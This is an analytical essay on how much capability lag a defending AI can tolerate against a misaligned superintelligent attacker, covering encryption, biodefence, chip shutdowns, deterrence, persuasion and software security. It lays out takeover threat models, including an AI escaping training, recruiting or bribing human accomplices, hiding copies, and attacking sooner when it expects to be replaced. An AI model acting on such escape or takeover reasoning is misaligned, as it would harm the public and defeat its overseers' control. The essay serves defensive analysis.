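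The calculation assumes that the attacker has no method much better than guessing, which nobody has proved for any practical cipher. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that for some problems, answers are easy to check but there is no fast general method for finding them. Raye notes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that if the conjecture is true, it holds for every possible reasoner. Even a proof wouldn't show that a cipher is secure, since a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in the cases that the cipher produces. Quantum computers would provide a partial shortcut. In principle, they could search 2²⁵⁶ keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a large one could break much of the public-key encryption now used to exchange keys.

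The one-time pad is an older method that needs no unproven assumption about the attacker's abilities. The sender combines each letter of the message with a letter from a random key that is just as long. ATTACK and DEFEND are equally likely to produce any given six-letter encrypted message, so intercepting it without the key gives even a very intelligent attacker no evidence about which was sent. This fits Yudkowsky's own account of the limits of inference, in which a bit carries no information about a quantity it has no correlation with. But the key has to be truly random, secret and never used twice, and the sender and receiver have to share it beforehand. The pad also hides only the contents of a message, so the defender needs a separate method to stop an attacker from altering or forging orders.

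### Checking the claims of a superior mind

A defender might also want to use answers from an AI it doesn't trust. It could do so safely if it could check answers it wasn't clever enough to find itself.

Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend claims that two balls, which look identical to you, are red and green. You hold them behind your back, flip a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you did. If the balls differ in colour, your friend always gets it right. If they are identical, even a superintelligence can only guess, so its chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

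Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover whose power may be unlimited. In the method known as the sum-check protocol, the prover claims that a certain polynomial in 100 variables adds up to K when you sum its values over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up. Instead they proceed as follows:

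1. The prover sends a polynomial s(x), which it claims is the sum with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = K.
3. The verifier picks a random number r, and the prover must now show that the sum with the first variable set to r equals s(r).
4. They repeat this for each of the other variables. At the end every variable has a value, and the verifier works out the original polynomial at that one point.

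If K is wrong, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. If no variable appears with a power above 3, a false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than three values of x, so it goes undetected in a round only if the verifier happens to choose one of those values. If the verifier chooses from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ numbers, with arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, the prover's chance of having a wrong K accepted after all 100 rounds is less than one in a quadrillion.

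In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that two sets of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the set of problems whose answers an efficient verifier can check by questioning an all-powerful prover. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a formal game of limited length. A weak verifier can therefore check the answers to some extremely hard questions.

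An interactive proof requires random numbers that the prover can't foresee, a verifier whose computer works correctly, and a precise mathematical claim. A superintelligence could use one to convince people that it had counted the solutions to an equation correctly, but not that a vaccine was harmless, because nobody can express "harmless" as a polynomial. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, even a superintelligence might not have enough computing power to act as the prover.

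### Going round the guarantee

The more serious threat is an attacker that gets around the mathematics, for example by bribing the clerk who knows the key or tampering with the machine that generates it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about noughts and crosses. An AI can't beat a competent human on the board, but it might turn some of its transistors into a wireless transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch the human in the face. *Rich domain* mentions a partial precedent. An evolutionary algorithm, which breeds designs by trial and error, once turned transistors into a radio to get a clock signal. That algorithm wasn't intelligent, so a defender can't prevent such surprises just by limiting how intelligent a system is.

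otto.barten and Martin call the danger of losing in one decisive domain the "single domain theorem". In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires once and threatens to fire again.

However, an attacker that goes around a defense usually still risks failure. Suppose it needs 20 human accomplices, and each person it approaches has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. Its chance of going unreported is 12%. If it is so persuasive that each person has only a 1% chance of reporting it, that figure rises to 82%. The defenders could respond by dividing up authority so that the attacker needs 200 accomplices, which would lower the figure to 13%. In this example, preparation offsets nearly all of the attacker's gain from being more persuasive. But dividing up authority is much more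 burdensome than using a longer encryption key, and nobody knows how persuasive the attacker could become.

New technology takes time to develop and build, which gives defenders a chance to notice. If the attacker needs two years to build a weapon and the defender has a 20% chance each month of discovering the project, the defender has a more than 99% chance of discovering it in time. If the attacker needs only three months, that chance falls to 49%. A more intelligent attacker would presumably hide better as well as work faster, so the defender could have both fewer months to discover the project and a lower chance of discovering it each month.

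Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that almost nobody tries to estimate how long a superintelligence would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need. Such estimates could make the disagreement much more concrete. Without them, the defenders can reply that a detour takes time and their critics that it may not take long, but neither side can show that it is right.

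### Technology nobody has thought of

A defender can prepare for bribery more easily than for a weapon that relies on facts the defender doesn't know, as an air conditioner relies on physics that nobody knew in the tenth century. *Strong uncontainability* gives arguments both for and against the idea that such weapons remain to be found. Human psychology is complicated, and people have repeatedly discovered surprising ways to exploit it. Past generations also had no idea how much science was left to discover, and we may not either. On the other hand, we know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The absence of visible aliens is also weak evidence against some other possibilities, such as faster-than-light travel, because aliens capable of it would probably have reached us by now.

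In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions, but wouldn't have been totally helpless. Scientists have predicted many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them.

How foreign the attacker's technology would look to the defender depends on how much science the attacker can do during the defender's lag. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people could do 50 years of thinking in six months, though it couldn't do 50 years of experiments. An engineer from 1976 would be amazed by a modern phone but could probably follow an explanation of most of its parts. At that speed of thinking, a six-month lag seems closer to the gap between 1976 and today than to the gap between the tenth century and the twentieth.

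This is only mildly reassuring, because surprises don't have to involve new science. The Inca emperor surely knew what an ambush was, but he didn't expect one from 168 men.

A defender can also block some attacks without foreseeing them. A long encryption key resists guessing in any order, and air filters similarly help against new viruses. Such defences weaken the argument that unforeseen options make defeat inevitable, because the attacker would have to find an option that was both unforeseen and outside what the defences cover. Surprise can also favour the weaker side. Yudkowsky notes that an AI that is less competent overall can still be unpredictable because it searches a different set of possibilities, and the amateurish program that beat KataGo did something similar.

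### Better than human, or arbitrarily capable

Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI that is better than humans and one that is arbitrarily capable. An AI could outperform every human at planning, persuasion and science and still be unable to take over the world. Many arguments about superintelligence establish that an AI would be better than humans and then rely on the assumption that it could do anything.

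In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd argues that defences like Buterin's apply to AGI but not really to a superintelligence that can innovate and strategise at a truly superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap that would provide months to years of improved safety. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky compares relying on today's safety methods to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, because nobody has ever met anything vastly more capable than humans. Methods that work on human-like AI might therefore fail on later systems.

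otto.barten replied to Herd that people seem to have very different ideas of how powerful AI will eventually become, and suggested that they might agree about defence once they had settled on a scenario. That is plausible. Herd's stopgap would count as success over a period of one year and failure over fifty. It would be worth a lot if defenders used the extra time to catch up, and very little if the attacker used it to get further ahead.

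### What a tolerable lag requires

The defender can tolerate a lag only if it could meet the bar against an equally capable attacker. If destroying civilisation is so easy that people would probably lose even to that attacker, the tolerable lag is negative.

The defender must also keep the combined risk from the attacker's routes within what the bar allows. Suppose there are 20 known routes to irrecoverable loss, and the defences limit the attacker to a 0.1% chance of success on each over the whole period. If the routes are independent, people have a 98% chance of surviving them all. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker succeeds by a method nobody has thought of, the chance of survival falls to 93%. Perfecting the defences on every known route would raise it only to 95%.

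Guarantees like encryption can almost eliminate the risk from some known routes of attack, however far behind the defender is. Beyond that, the tolerable lag depends on how quickly the risk from unknown methods rises as the attacker gets further ahead. If it rises slowly, or if working around the guarantees takes long enough for defenders to notice and respond, people could survive with a defender that was well behind. But requiring a 99% chance of survival would mean keeping the risk from unknown methods below 1%, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that. *Real is rich* suggests assuming at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence with more than very limited options is cognitively uncontainable. If every uncontainable attacker won, no defence could offer more than a 67% chance of survival.

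## Domains in which a lag may be survivable

How much lag a defender can survive in a domain depends on how many resources defence takes compared with attack, and on what happens when the defence fails. A long encryption key can stop an attacker that is decades ahead, but a clerk who knows the key might take a bribe from an attacker no more capable than the defender. Most of what people would have to protect falls between these two cases.

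### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for wars of conquest as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The ratio can be converted into a survivable lag. If the ratio is 3, and the effect of each dollar doubles every four months, a defender with the same budget as its attacker can be about six months behind and still hold off the attack.

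Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio of attack spending to defence spending needed for an attack to succeed often changes as both sides spend more. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, it may take more or less than $6 million to beat $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans took advantage of the gap.

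The simplest model is of an invasion. Suppose the attacker can strike at ten points along a front, and one unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at any of them. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker sends a full unit to as many points as it can. If both sides have three units, the defender has 0.3 at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of three points, loses 0.6 at each and gets 0.4 through, for a total of 1.2.

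| Defender's force | Gets through if the attacker's force is equal | Force needed to get one unit through | That force divided by the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Nothing | No force is enough | No limit |

The last column shows the offence-defence balance for an attacker that wants to get one unit through. When both sides grow from one unit to two, the attacker benefits because it can concentrate its new troops and the defender can't. When they grow from three units to five, the defender benefits because it is filling the gaps. At five units, the defender has half a unit everywhere, and the attacker can't fit enough troops at any point to overcome that. Against those five units, an attacker with a thousand does no better than one with five, so the defender can hold out however badly it is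 outnumbered.

The defender can survive only a limited lag in quality. If each attacker is worth more than two defenders, the attackers break through even where the defender has packed in as many troops as the ground will hold. If quality doubles every four months, a defender in this model can therefore be at most four months behind, even at full density. The attacker could also find new places to strike. If the front grew from ten points to twenty and each side had five units, 2.5 attacking units would get through, about twice the worst result in the table.

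Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Full coverage of a point stops attacks there, the defender can eventually cover every point fully, the attacker can exploit gaps until then, and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether. They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Missile defence probably doesn't fit, because a ship can't fill the sky around it with interceptors. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred.

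These models are idealised and include only one round of fighting, and Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. But the models give a reason to doubt anyone who says that AI favours attack or defence in general without saying what share of the possible points of attack the defender has protected.

### Four tests

Coverage is only part of what makes a domain forgiving. Four questions help to identify domains where a defender could be well behind and still hold out, with "yes" favouring the defender each time:

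- Does one countermeasure stop a whole class of attacks?
- Can people build the defence before the attack?
- Can people survive a single failure?
- Can the defender recover and learn from it?

Countermeasures that stop a whole class of attacks are the main reason to think a less capable defender could succeed. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* describes the attacker's problem as proving that a hole exists and the defender's as proving that none does. A defender that has to search for holes one by one is at a disadvantage if the attacker searches better, but defenders can sometimes close a whole category of holes without identifying the individual holes in it.

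Suppose there are a thousand possible airborne diseases, and the defender has vaccines for 990 of them. A more knowledgeable attacker will pick one of the other ten. Filtering the air works against all thousand, because they all travel through it. The attacker could still use its extra knowledge to find an attack that the filters don't stop, such as contaminating food, or try to get someone to switch the filters off.

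Building defences in advance matters because a finished defence doesn't depend on thinking as fast as the attacker. An air filter installed this year won't clean less air next year merely because the attacker has become more intelligent.

How reliable the defence has to be depends on the consequences of failure. If one failure is fatal, the defender needs a near-perfect record, because the attacker only has to get through the weakest point. If people can survive failures and learn from them, a defender that loses often at first may still win.

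### Biological defence

Defences against disease do well on the first two tests. Air disinfection and good masks work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified, and people can have both in place before an outbreak. Sewage monitoring can also detect unknown pathogens if it looks for any genetic material that is spreading quickly. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak twelve days sooner means facing a sixteenth as many cases.

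None of these measures has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect five others, and that clean air, masks and staying at home when ill each halve transmission. Each infected person then infects 0.625 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the attacker found a disease that spread twice as easily, the figure would be 1.25 and the outbreak would grow, but one more measure of the same strength would bring it back to 0.625. The defender can make up for the attacker's better biology with more of the same cheap equipment, at least up to a point.

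Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how this might look in 2042. Filtered air has already slowed a new virus, pocket devices detect it, and about 60% of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months. Simulations in the story suggest that, twenty years earlier, it would have been five times worse than Covid. The story is an illustration, not evidence that the measures would work. The pocket devices also need a software update for each new virus, which makes them less general than the filters.

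Very little of this exists on the necessary scale. Few buildings have air cleaning designed to stop an epidemic, and hospitals in many countries ran short of masks in early 2020. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, but he argues that a scenario which gives the attacker extraordinary technology within four years should give the defenders some too. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings by then.

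Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular strategy of this kind, including a biological one, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. Viliam, a commenter on his post, adds that an attacker would also have time to prepare. It could make preparing for disasters unfashionable, then use other means against the few people who had still prepared. This objection is fair against a defence that only enthusiasts adopt, but weaker against equipment that building codes require everywhere.

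otto.barten and Martin's survey of domains rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present. They call their ratings speculative. If they are right, the tolerable lag in biology is currently small or negative, but it could grow a lot without any improvement in the defender's intelligence, because what is missing is mostly equipment. Biology does worse on the other two tests. People can survive a local outbreak and learn from it, but they might not survive the worst possible pandemic.

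### Chips and electricity

An AI needs computers and electricity, so people could limit what an attacker can do by restricting its access to them, even if they don't understand its plans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips to uranium and calls for governments to track the chips, stop smuggling and require features that report a chip's location.

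Buterin goes further in *d/acc*, proposing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years in an emergency. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so no government could secretly exempt its own.

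This arrangement reverses the usual weakest-link problem, because the attacker has to keep all three bodies signing and fails if any one refuses. If it has an independent 80% chance of persuading or coercing each one, it has only about a 51% chance of getting all three. It also can't forge the signatures just by being more intelligent, unless it breaks the cryptography.

A shutdown would stop the defender's chips too. If both sides lose 99% of their computing power, the ratio between them stays the same. People would gain time to prepare, and their numbers and factories would matter more. Buterin thinks a year of emergency work could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. But he exempts consumer hardware to avoid putting kill switches in everyone's laptop, and in the Washington exercise the rogue AI was hiding on a handful of computers. Chips made before the rule took effect wouldn't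 have the switch either.

Cutting the electricity is cruder. It works on any data centre that depends on the public grid, but it may also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Buterin favours solar panels and batteries because they make communities harder to disrupt, but they would also make a hidden data centre harder to switch off.

A defender AI that is far behind can still hold off an attacker through physical control, as long as the attacker depends on chips and power stations that people can find and switch off. Physical control achieves very little once the attacker has its own chips and power stations, or can run well enough on ordinary computers. People would probably get few chances to learn from a mistake, because an attacker that has escaped once can keep copies of itself elsewhere.

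### Deterrence

A side that can't stop an attack may still deter it by threatening to retaliate. This needs no skill at defence, so it could in principle let a much weaker side hold off a stronger one.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version of this for governments, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Any state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by methods that range from hacking to bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage might stop a government from creating the attacker in the first place. Deterring an AI that already exists is harder, because it has no territory or citizens to lose as a government does.

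Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at W, a failed one at F and leaving things as they are at Q. If its chance of success is p, attacking is worthwhile when:

p × W + (1 − p) × F > Q

If the AI values a successful attack (W) at 100, a failed attack (F) at 0 and not attacking (Q) at 30, it attacks only if its chance of success is above 30%. But if it expects its developers to replace it within months, Q is close to 0 and almost any chance is worth taking. otto.barten and Martin make this argument, though they use it to predict early, clumsy attacks that people might survive.

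Retaliation could lower F below 0, but only if people can find and destroy something the AI values. An AI with hidden copies has no single target comparable to a capital city. Nuclear weapons would also kill many of the people the defender is trying to protect, which makes the threat hard to believe.

A larger lag makes this worse, since p rises as the attacker gets further ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, shoot down missiles or confuse commanders about what is happening. They are writing about states using such technology, but a misaligned AI could use it too.

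People could instead try to raise Q by offering the AI something it wants. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson argues that humans have an advantage in making deals because they can commit themselves through legal institutions, whereas an AI plotting a takeover is openly planning to break its word to everyone else. If several misaligned AIs were conspiring, one might also inform on the others. Lukas Finnveden replies that people probably wouldn't offer enough to satisfy an AI that wanted a large share of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis replies that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence. Deals seem most promising in the narrow range of cases where the AI wants little and isn't yet sure of winning.

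### Persuasion

Today's AI systems are better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them.

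Random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours each. After coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

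The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

That suggests a defence that requires no intelligence. A rule that slowed down messages to people in sensitive jobs would remove this advantage from any AI that relied on it, however capable it was. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater, and a superintelligence might have methods that need few words, such as offering a bribe.

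A weaker AI might protect a listener by advising them during the conversation. The experiments offer only indirect evidence for this, because they compared persuaders and didn't give listeners an adviser. An adviser could read as fast as the persuader wrote, and 37 claims wouldn't overwhelm it. It could also check those claims. People badly need that help, because the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

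But fact-checking has limits. Accurate claims persuaded people about as well as false ones, so an attacker could tell only the truth and leave out facts that hurt its case. An adviser would have to notice what was missing, which takes more knowledge than checking what is there. The adviser also might not be able to check claims about science that only the attacker understood. And if the two AIs disagreed, the listener would have to decide which one to believe. Finnveden expects that at some level of AI capability, people would no longer be able to settle arguments about which AIs were misaligned.

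The defender also benefits because the effects of AI persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A waiting period would therefore protect decisions that can wait, such as a vote on a treaty, but not a guard's decision tonight about whether to open a door. A lag seems more survivable when the target is public opinion than when it is a few key individuals, because a population can change its mind again and no single person's mistake is fatal.

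### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Most of these proposals fit into d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), a programme that Buterin first described in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and choosing ones that stay safe whoever is in charge. A world where defence is easy doesn't need a single powerful protector, which might itself become the threat.

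He found especially compelling the objection that there may not be time to build all these defences if superintelligence is about six years away, so people also have to slow down the dangerous technology. His emergency limit on computing power is partly a response to this. He would first try making people legally liable for the harm AI does, including the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. That would give hospitals and power companies a reason to improve their security before an attack.

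Kokotajlo objects that society can't deal with some threats by protecting the victims. It catches murderers, for example, because it can't give everyone body armour. He thinks superintelligence is this kind of threat, so the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, even if some weaker ones aren't. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, provided at least one of them had aligned its AI.

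Another commenter, Abram Demski, asks who would develop the defences. In AI 2027 all the best AIs belong to one misaligned coalition, which could fail to invent the defences that would stop it, or produce poor versions. Davidson suggests asking human experts to list the fifty best ideas themselves, since it would be suspicious if the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what counted as suspicious. An AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out only the ones that mattered.

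Demski's objection is strong against technologies that haven't been invented yet, but much weaker against air filters, masks and registers of chips. People already know how to make these, and could install them before any AI was capable of sabotaging the work. But they might not, so the programme could fail even if every technology in it worked. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, and that even Covid didn't lead governments to invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

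### How the domains compare

The lags in this table are rough judgements. They also apply to each domain separately, so an attacker that finds one domain well defended may try another.

| Domain | One measure stops a class of attacks | Can be ready in advance | People survive one failure | Defender can recover and learn | Lag it seems to forgive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Yes, for airborne pathogens | Yes, but mostly isn't | Depends on the disease | Yes, after a limited outbreak | Possibly years with wide deployment, little today | Weak: sound principles, but no test against an intelligent attacker |
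| Chips and electricity | Yes, for AIs that need large data centres | Yes, for new chips | Probably not, if the AI escapes | Rarely | Large before escape, small afterwards | Weak: untried proposals |
| Deterrence | Yes, if the AI fears retaliation | Yes | Probably not | Rarely | Small, and shrinking as the attacker improves | Weak: analogies with nuclear-armed states |
| Persuasion of the public | Partly, through limits on speed and volume | Yes | Usually | Yes | Perhaps months | Good on today's persuaders, poor on AI advisers |
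| Persuasion of key individuals | Partly, through divided authority | Yes | Only if no one person can cause disaster | Sometimes | Small | Poor: mostly inference from experiments on the public |

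## Whether a weaker AI can secure software against a stronger one

Most things a defender would rely on, including encryption, power stations and data-centre monitors, run on ordinary software, which has flaws. Software also provides the most direct evidence about capability gaps, because in 2026 people had AI models of different strengths search the same browsers and operating systems for flaws.

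### A program with a thousand flaws

Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws. The defender finds and fixes 95% of them, and the attacker can find 99%. If the attacker finds everything the defender finds, it knows about 990 flaws. The defender has fixed 950 of those, which leaves the attacker 40 to exploit. If their discoveries are independent, the attacker finds 99% of the 50 flaws the defender missed, which is about 50.

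The overlap between the two searches hardly matters here because the attacker finds nearly every flaw, but it matters much more when both sides miss most of them. If each side finds only 30% of the flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit when both find the same ones, and 210 when their discoveries are independent.

The table shows what share of the flaws the defender has to fix if the attacker can find 99%.

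| Expected flaws left for the attacker | Share to fix if the attacker finds all that the defender finds | Share to fix if discoveries are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98.99% |
| 1 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98.999% | 99.999% |

Software with an average of one remaining flaw is not safe, because if the defender's misses are random, there is only a 37% chance that no flaws remain. Raising that chance to 99% requires an average of about 0.01 remaining flaws.

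If the share of flaws each side misses halves every four months, a defender that misses 5% is a little over nine months behind an attacker that misses 1%. If that lag stays the same and nobody adds new code, the 40 remaining flaws fall to 20 after four months, 10 after eight, and fewer than one after about 21 months. A constant lag gets less dangerous over time when the code doesn't change, because the supply of flaws is finite. Most programs do keep changing, though, and every change can add flaws.

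Fixes can also fail. If 7% of the defender's 950 fixes were incomplete, about 66 more flaws would stay open, more than the 40 it missed. That defender would gain more from testing its fixes than from a better model.

### Layered defences

A single flaw often isn't enough for an attacker. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) explains that the company's Firefox browser runs each website in its own sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays web pages with a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

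Suppose an attacker needs one usable flaw in each of three layers, and the remaining flaws are randomly distributed.

| Expected flaws left in each layer | Attacker gets through one layer | Attacker gets through all three |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| 1 | 63% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |

Three layers add almost no protection when 40 flaws are spread across them. Once the defender has removed nearly all the flaws, the layers reduce a 10% risk to 0.1%. With layers, a defender can therefore be further from perfect, but it still can't leave dozens of flaws behind. The calculation also assumes the layers are independent, and a single flaw in the processor could defeat all of them.

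### Do flaws run out?

Long before AI could search for software flaws, security researchers argued about whether finding and fixing them depletes the supply. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) examined four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws. If the supply is practically endless, fixing one flaw barely reduces an attacker's chances of finding another.

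Rescorla concluded that announcing a flaw might even do harm, because attackers read the announcement and many users are slow to update. Let C₁ be the damage from secret attacks before the announcement, C₂ the damage from public attacks after it, and p the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Announcing it reduces the expected damage only if:

p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

If C₁ is a quarter of C₂, then p has to be above 80%. Rescorla thought p was low because different people examine different parts of a program and should find mostly different flaws. In a mailing-list discussion that year, a critic replied that in his experience people tended to find the same flaws, and Rescorla accepted that the question was open.

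In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter got a more hopeful result from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They checked old versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the flaws present at the start of a seven-and-a-half-year period, people reported 58 in the first half and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end. Progress was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the flaws eventually reported.

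Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became more secure with age, but developers did not necessarily write safer new code than before. So old flaws seem to run out, but new code may keep adding more.

The best historical evidence on how often different parties find the same flaws comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the research institute RAND. It examined a private stock of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about. They lasted 6.9 years on average, and about a quarter lasted at least a decade (The Intercept, 2017). According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 5.7% of a given stock after one year and 40% after fourteen.

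This low overlap could occur even if the searchers had the same talents, because two searchers who each find a few of many flaws will rarely find the same one. If the searches were independent, the RAND figure implies that outsiders were finding only about 5.7% of all such flaws each year. In those conditions, a defender could fix every flaw it found and barely hinder an attacker. AI changes this mainly by letting both sides search far more of the software.

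### Mozilla's search of Firefox

In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in Firefox. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of them to an early version of that model, which Anthropic had released to a limited group. At the 2025 rate, fixing those 271 bugs would have taken nearly a year. Some of the bugs that AI found in Firefox were 15 or 20 years old.

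A stronger searcher found hundreds of bugs in Firefox that security researchers had missed over decades of study. An observer in 2025 might not have expected this, because the monthly number of fixes had been steady. The finding makes Ozment and Schechter's result less reassuring, since a falling rate of discovery may only show that the current searchers are running out of flaws they can find. Ozment and Schechter point out that their data didn't record how hard people were looking or how skilled they were.

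The search also gives a rough idea of how many bugs a defender with a weaker model could miss. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, released about two months before the Mythos announcement, had led to fixes for 22 security bugs in an earlier version of Firefox. A defender that stopped there would have left at least 271 for an attacker with Mythos. However, Mozilla had also built a much better harness (the software around the model) in the meantime, and found many more bugs when it ran Opus 4.6 in it. Some of the difference between 22 and 271 therefore comes from the harness, which a defender can improve without a stronger model.

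It is less clear how dangerous the 271 bugs were. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that Mozilla's advisory credited Claude with only three of the more than 40 flaws listed, and inferred that many of Claude's other finds were probably minor. Mozilla later explained that it lists internally discovered bugs in large batches, and that it had rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. But Mozilla rates bugs by symptoms, such as how the program crashes, and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could use them, so the number of exploitable flaws could be well below 180.

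Mozilla's logs also contain good evidence that blocking a whole class of attacks can work. Human researchers had previously found several ways to escape the sandbox by the same method. Mozilla changed the browser's design so that the method stopped working, rather than fixing each escape separately. Mythos tried the method many times and failed every time. The defence's designers had never seen Mythos, so this is a small example of a defence holding against a stronger bug-finder than they had in mind. The same project did, however, find a gap in another of Firefox's protective layers.

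In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that defenders now have a chance to win decisively. Attackers used to have an advantage, it says, because skilled humans could find bugs that machines missed. An attacker could spend months of human effort on one bug, while the defender had to protect everything. If AI can find every bug a human can, that advantage disappears. Mozilla even claims that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

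This argument is strong when the attackers are human. Against a misaligned superintelligence, it works only if the defender's AI can find every bug the superintelligence can. Otherwise the old gap returns, this time between the bugs the defender's AI can find and those the superintelligence can find. Mozilla says Mythos matched the best human researchers, but nobody knows how many flaws those researchers would miss.

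Mozilla hadn't run out of bugs to find by November either. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that it was still using leading AI models to find and fix them, and that many recent releases contained more security fixes. Mozilla had also begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory bug it discovered internally, which would raise its public totals even if it found no more bugs than before. Outsiders therefore can't tell from those totals whether Firefox is running out of flaws.

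### What weaker models miss

Two companies tested whether weaker models could find the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both sell tools for finding flaws, so both had a commercial interest in the answer.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026) describes tests by the security company AISLE, which gave eight small or inexpensive models the one function (a short section of a program) that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

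Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test, in which Semgrep gave five models whole files and eight attempts each to find the flaw. None of the 40 attempts on the OpenBSD flaw gave a completely correct answer. The models did much better when shown only the relevant function.

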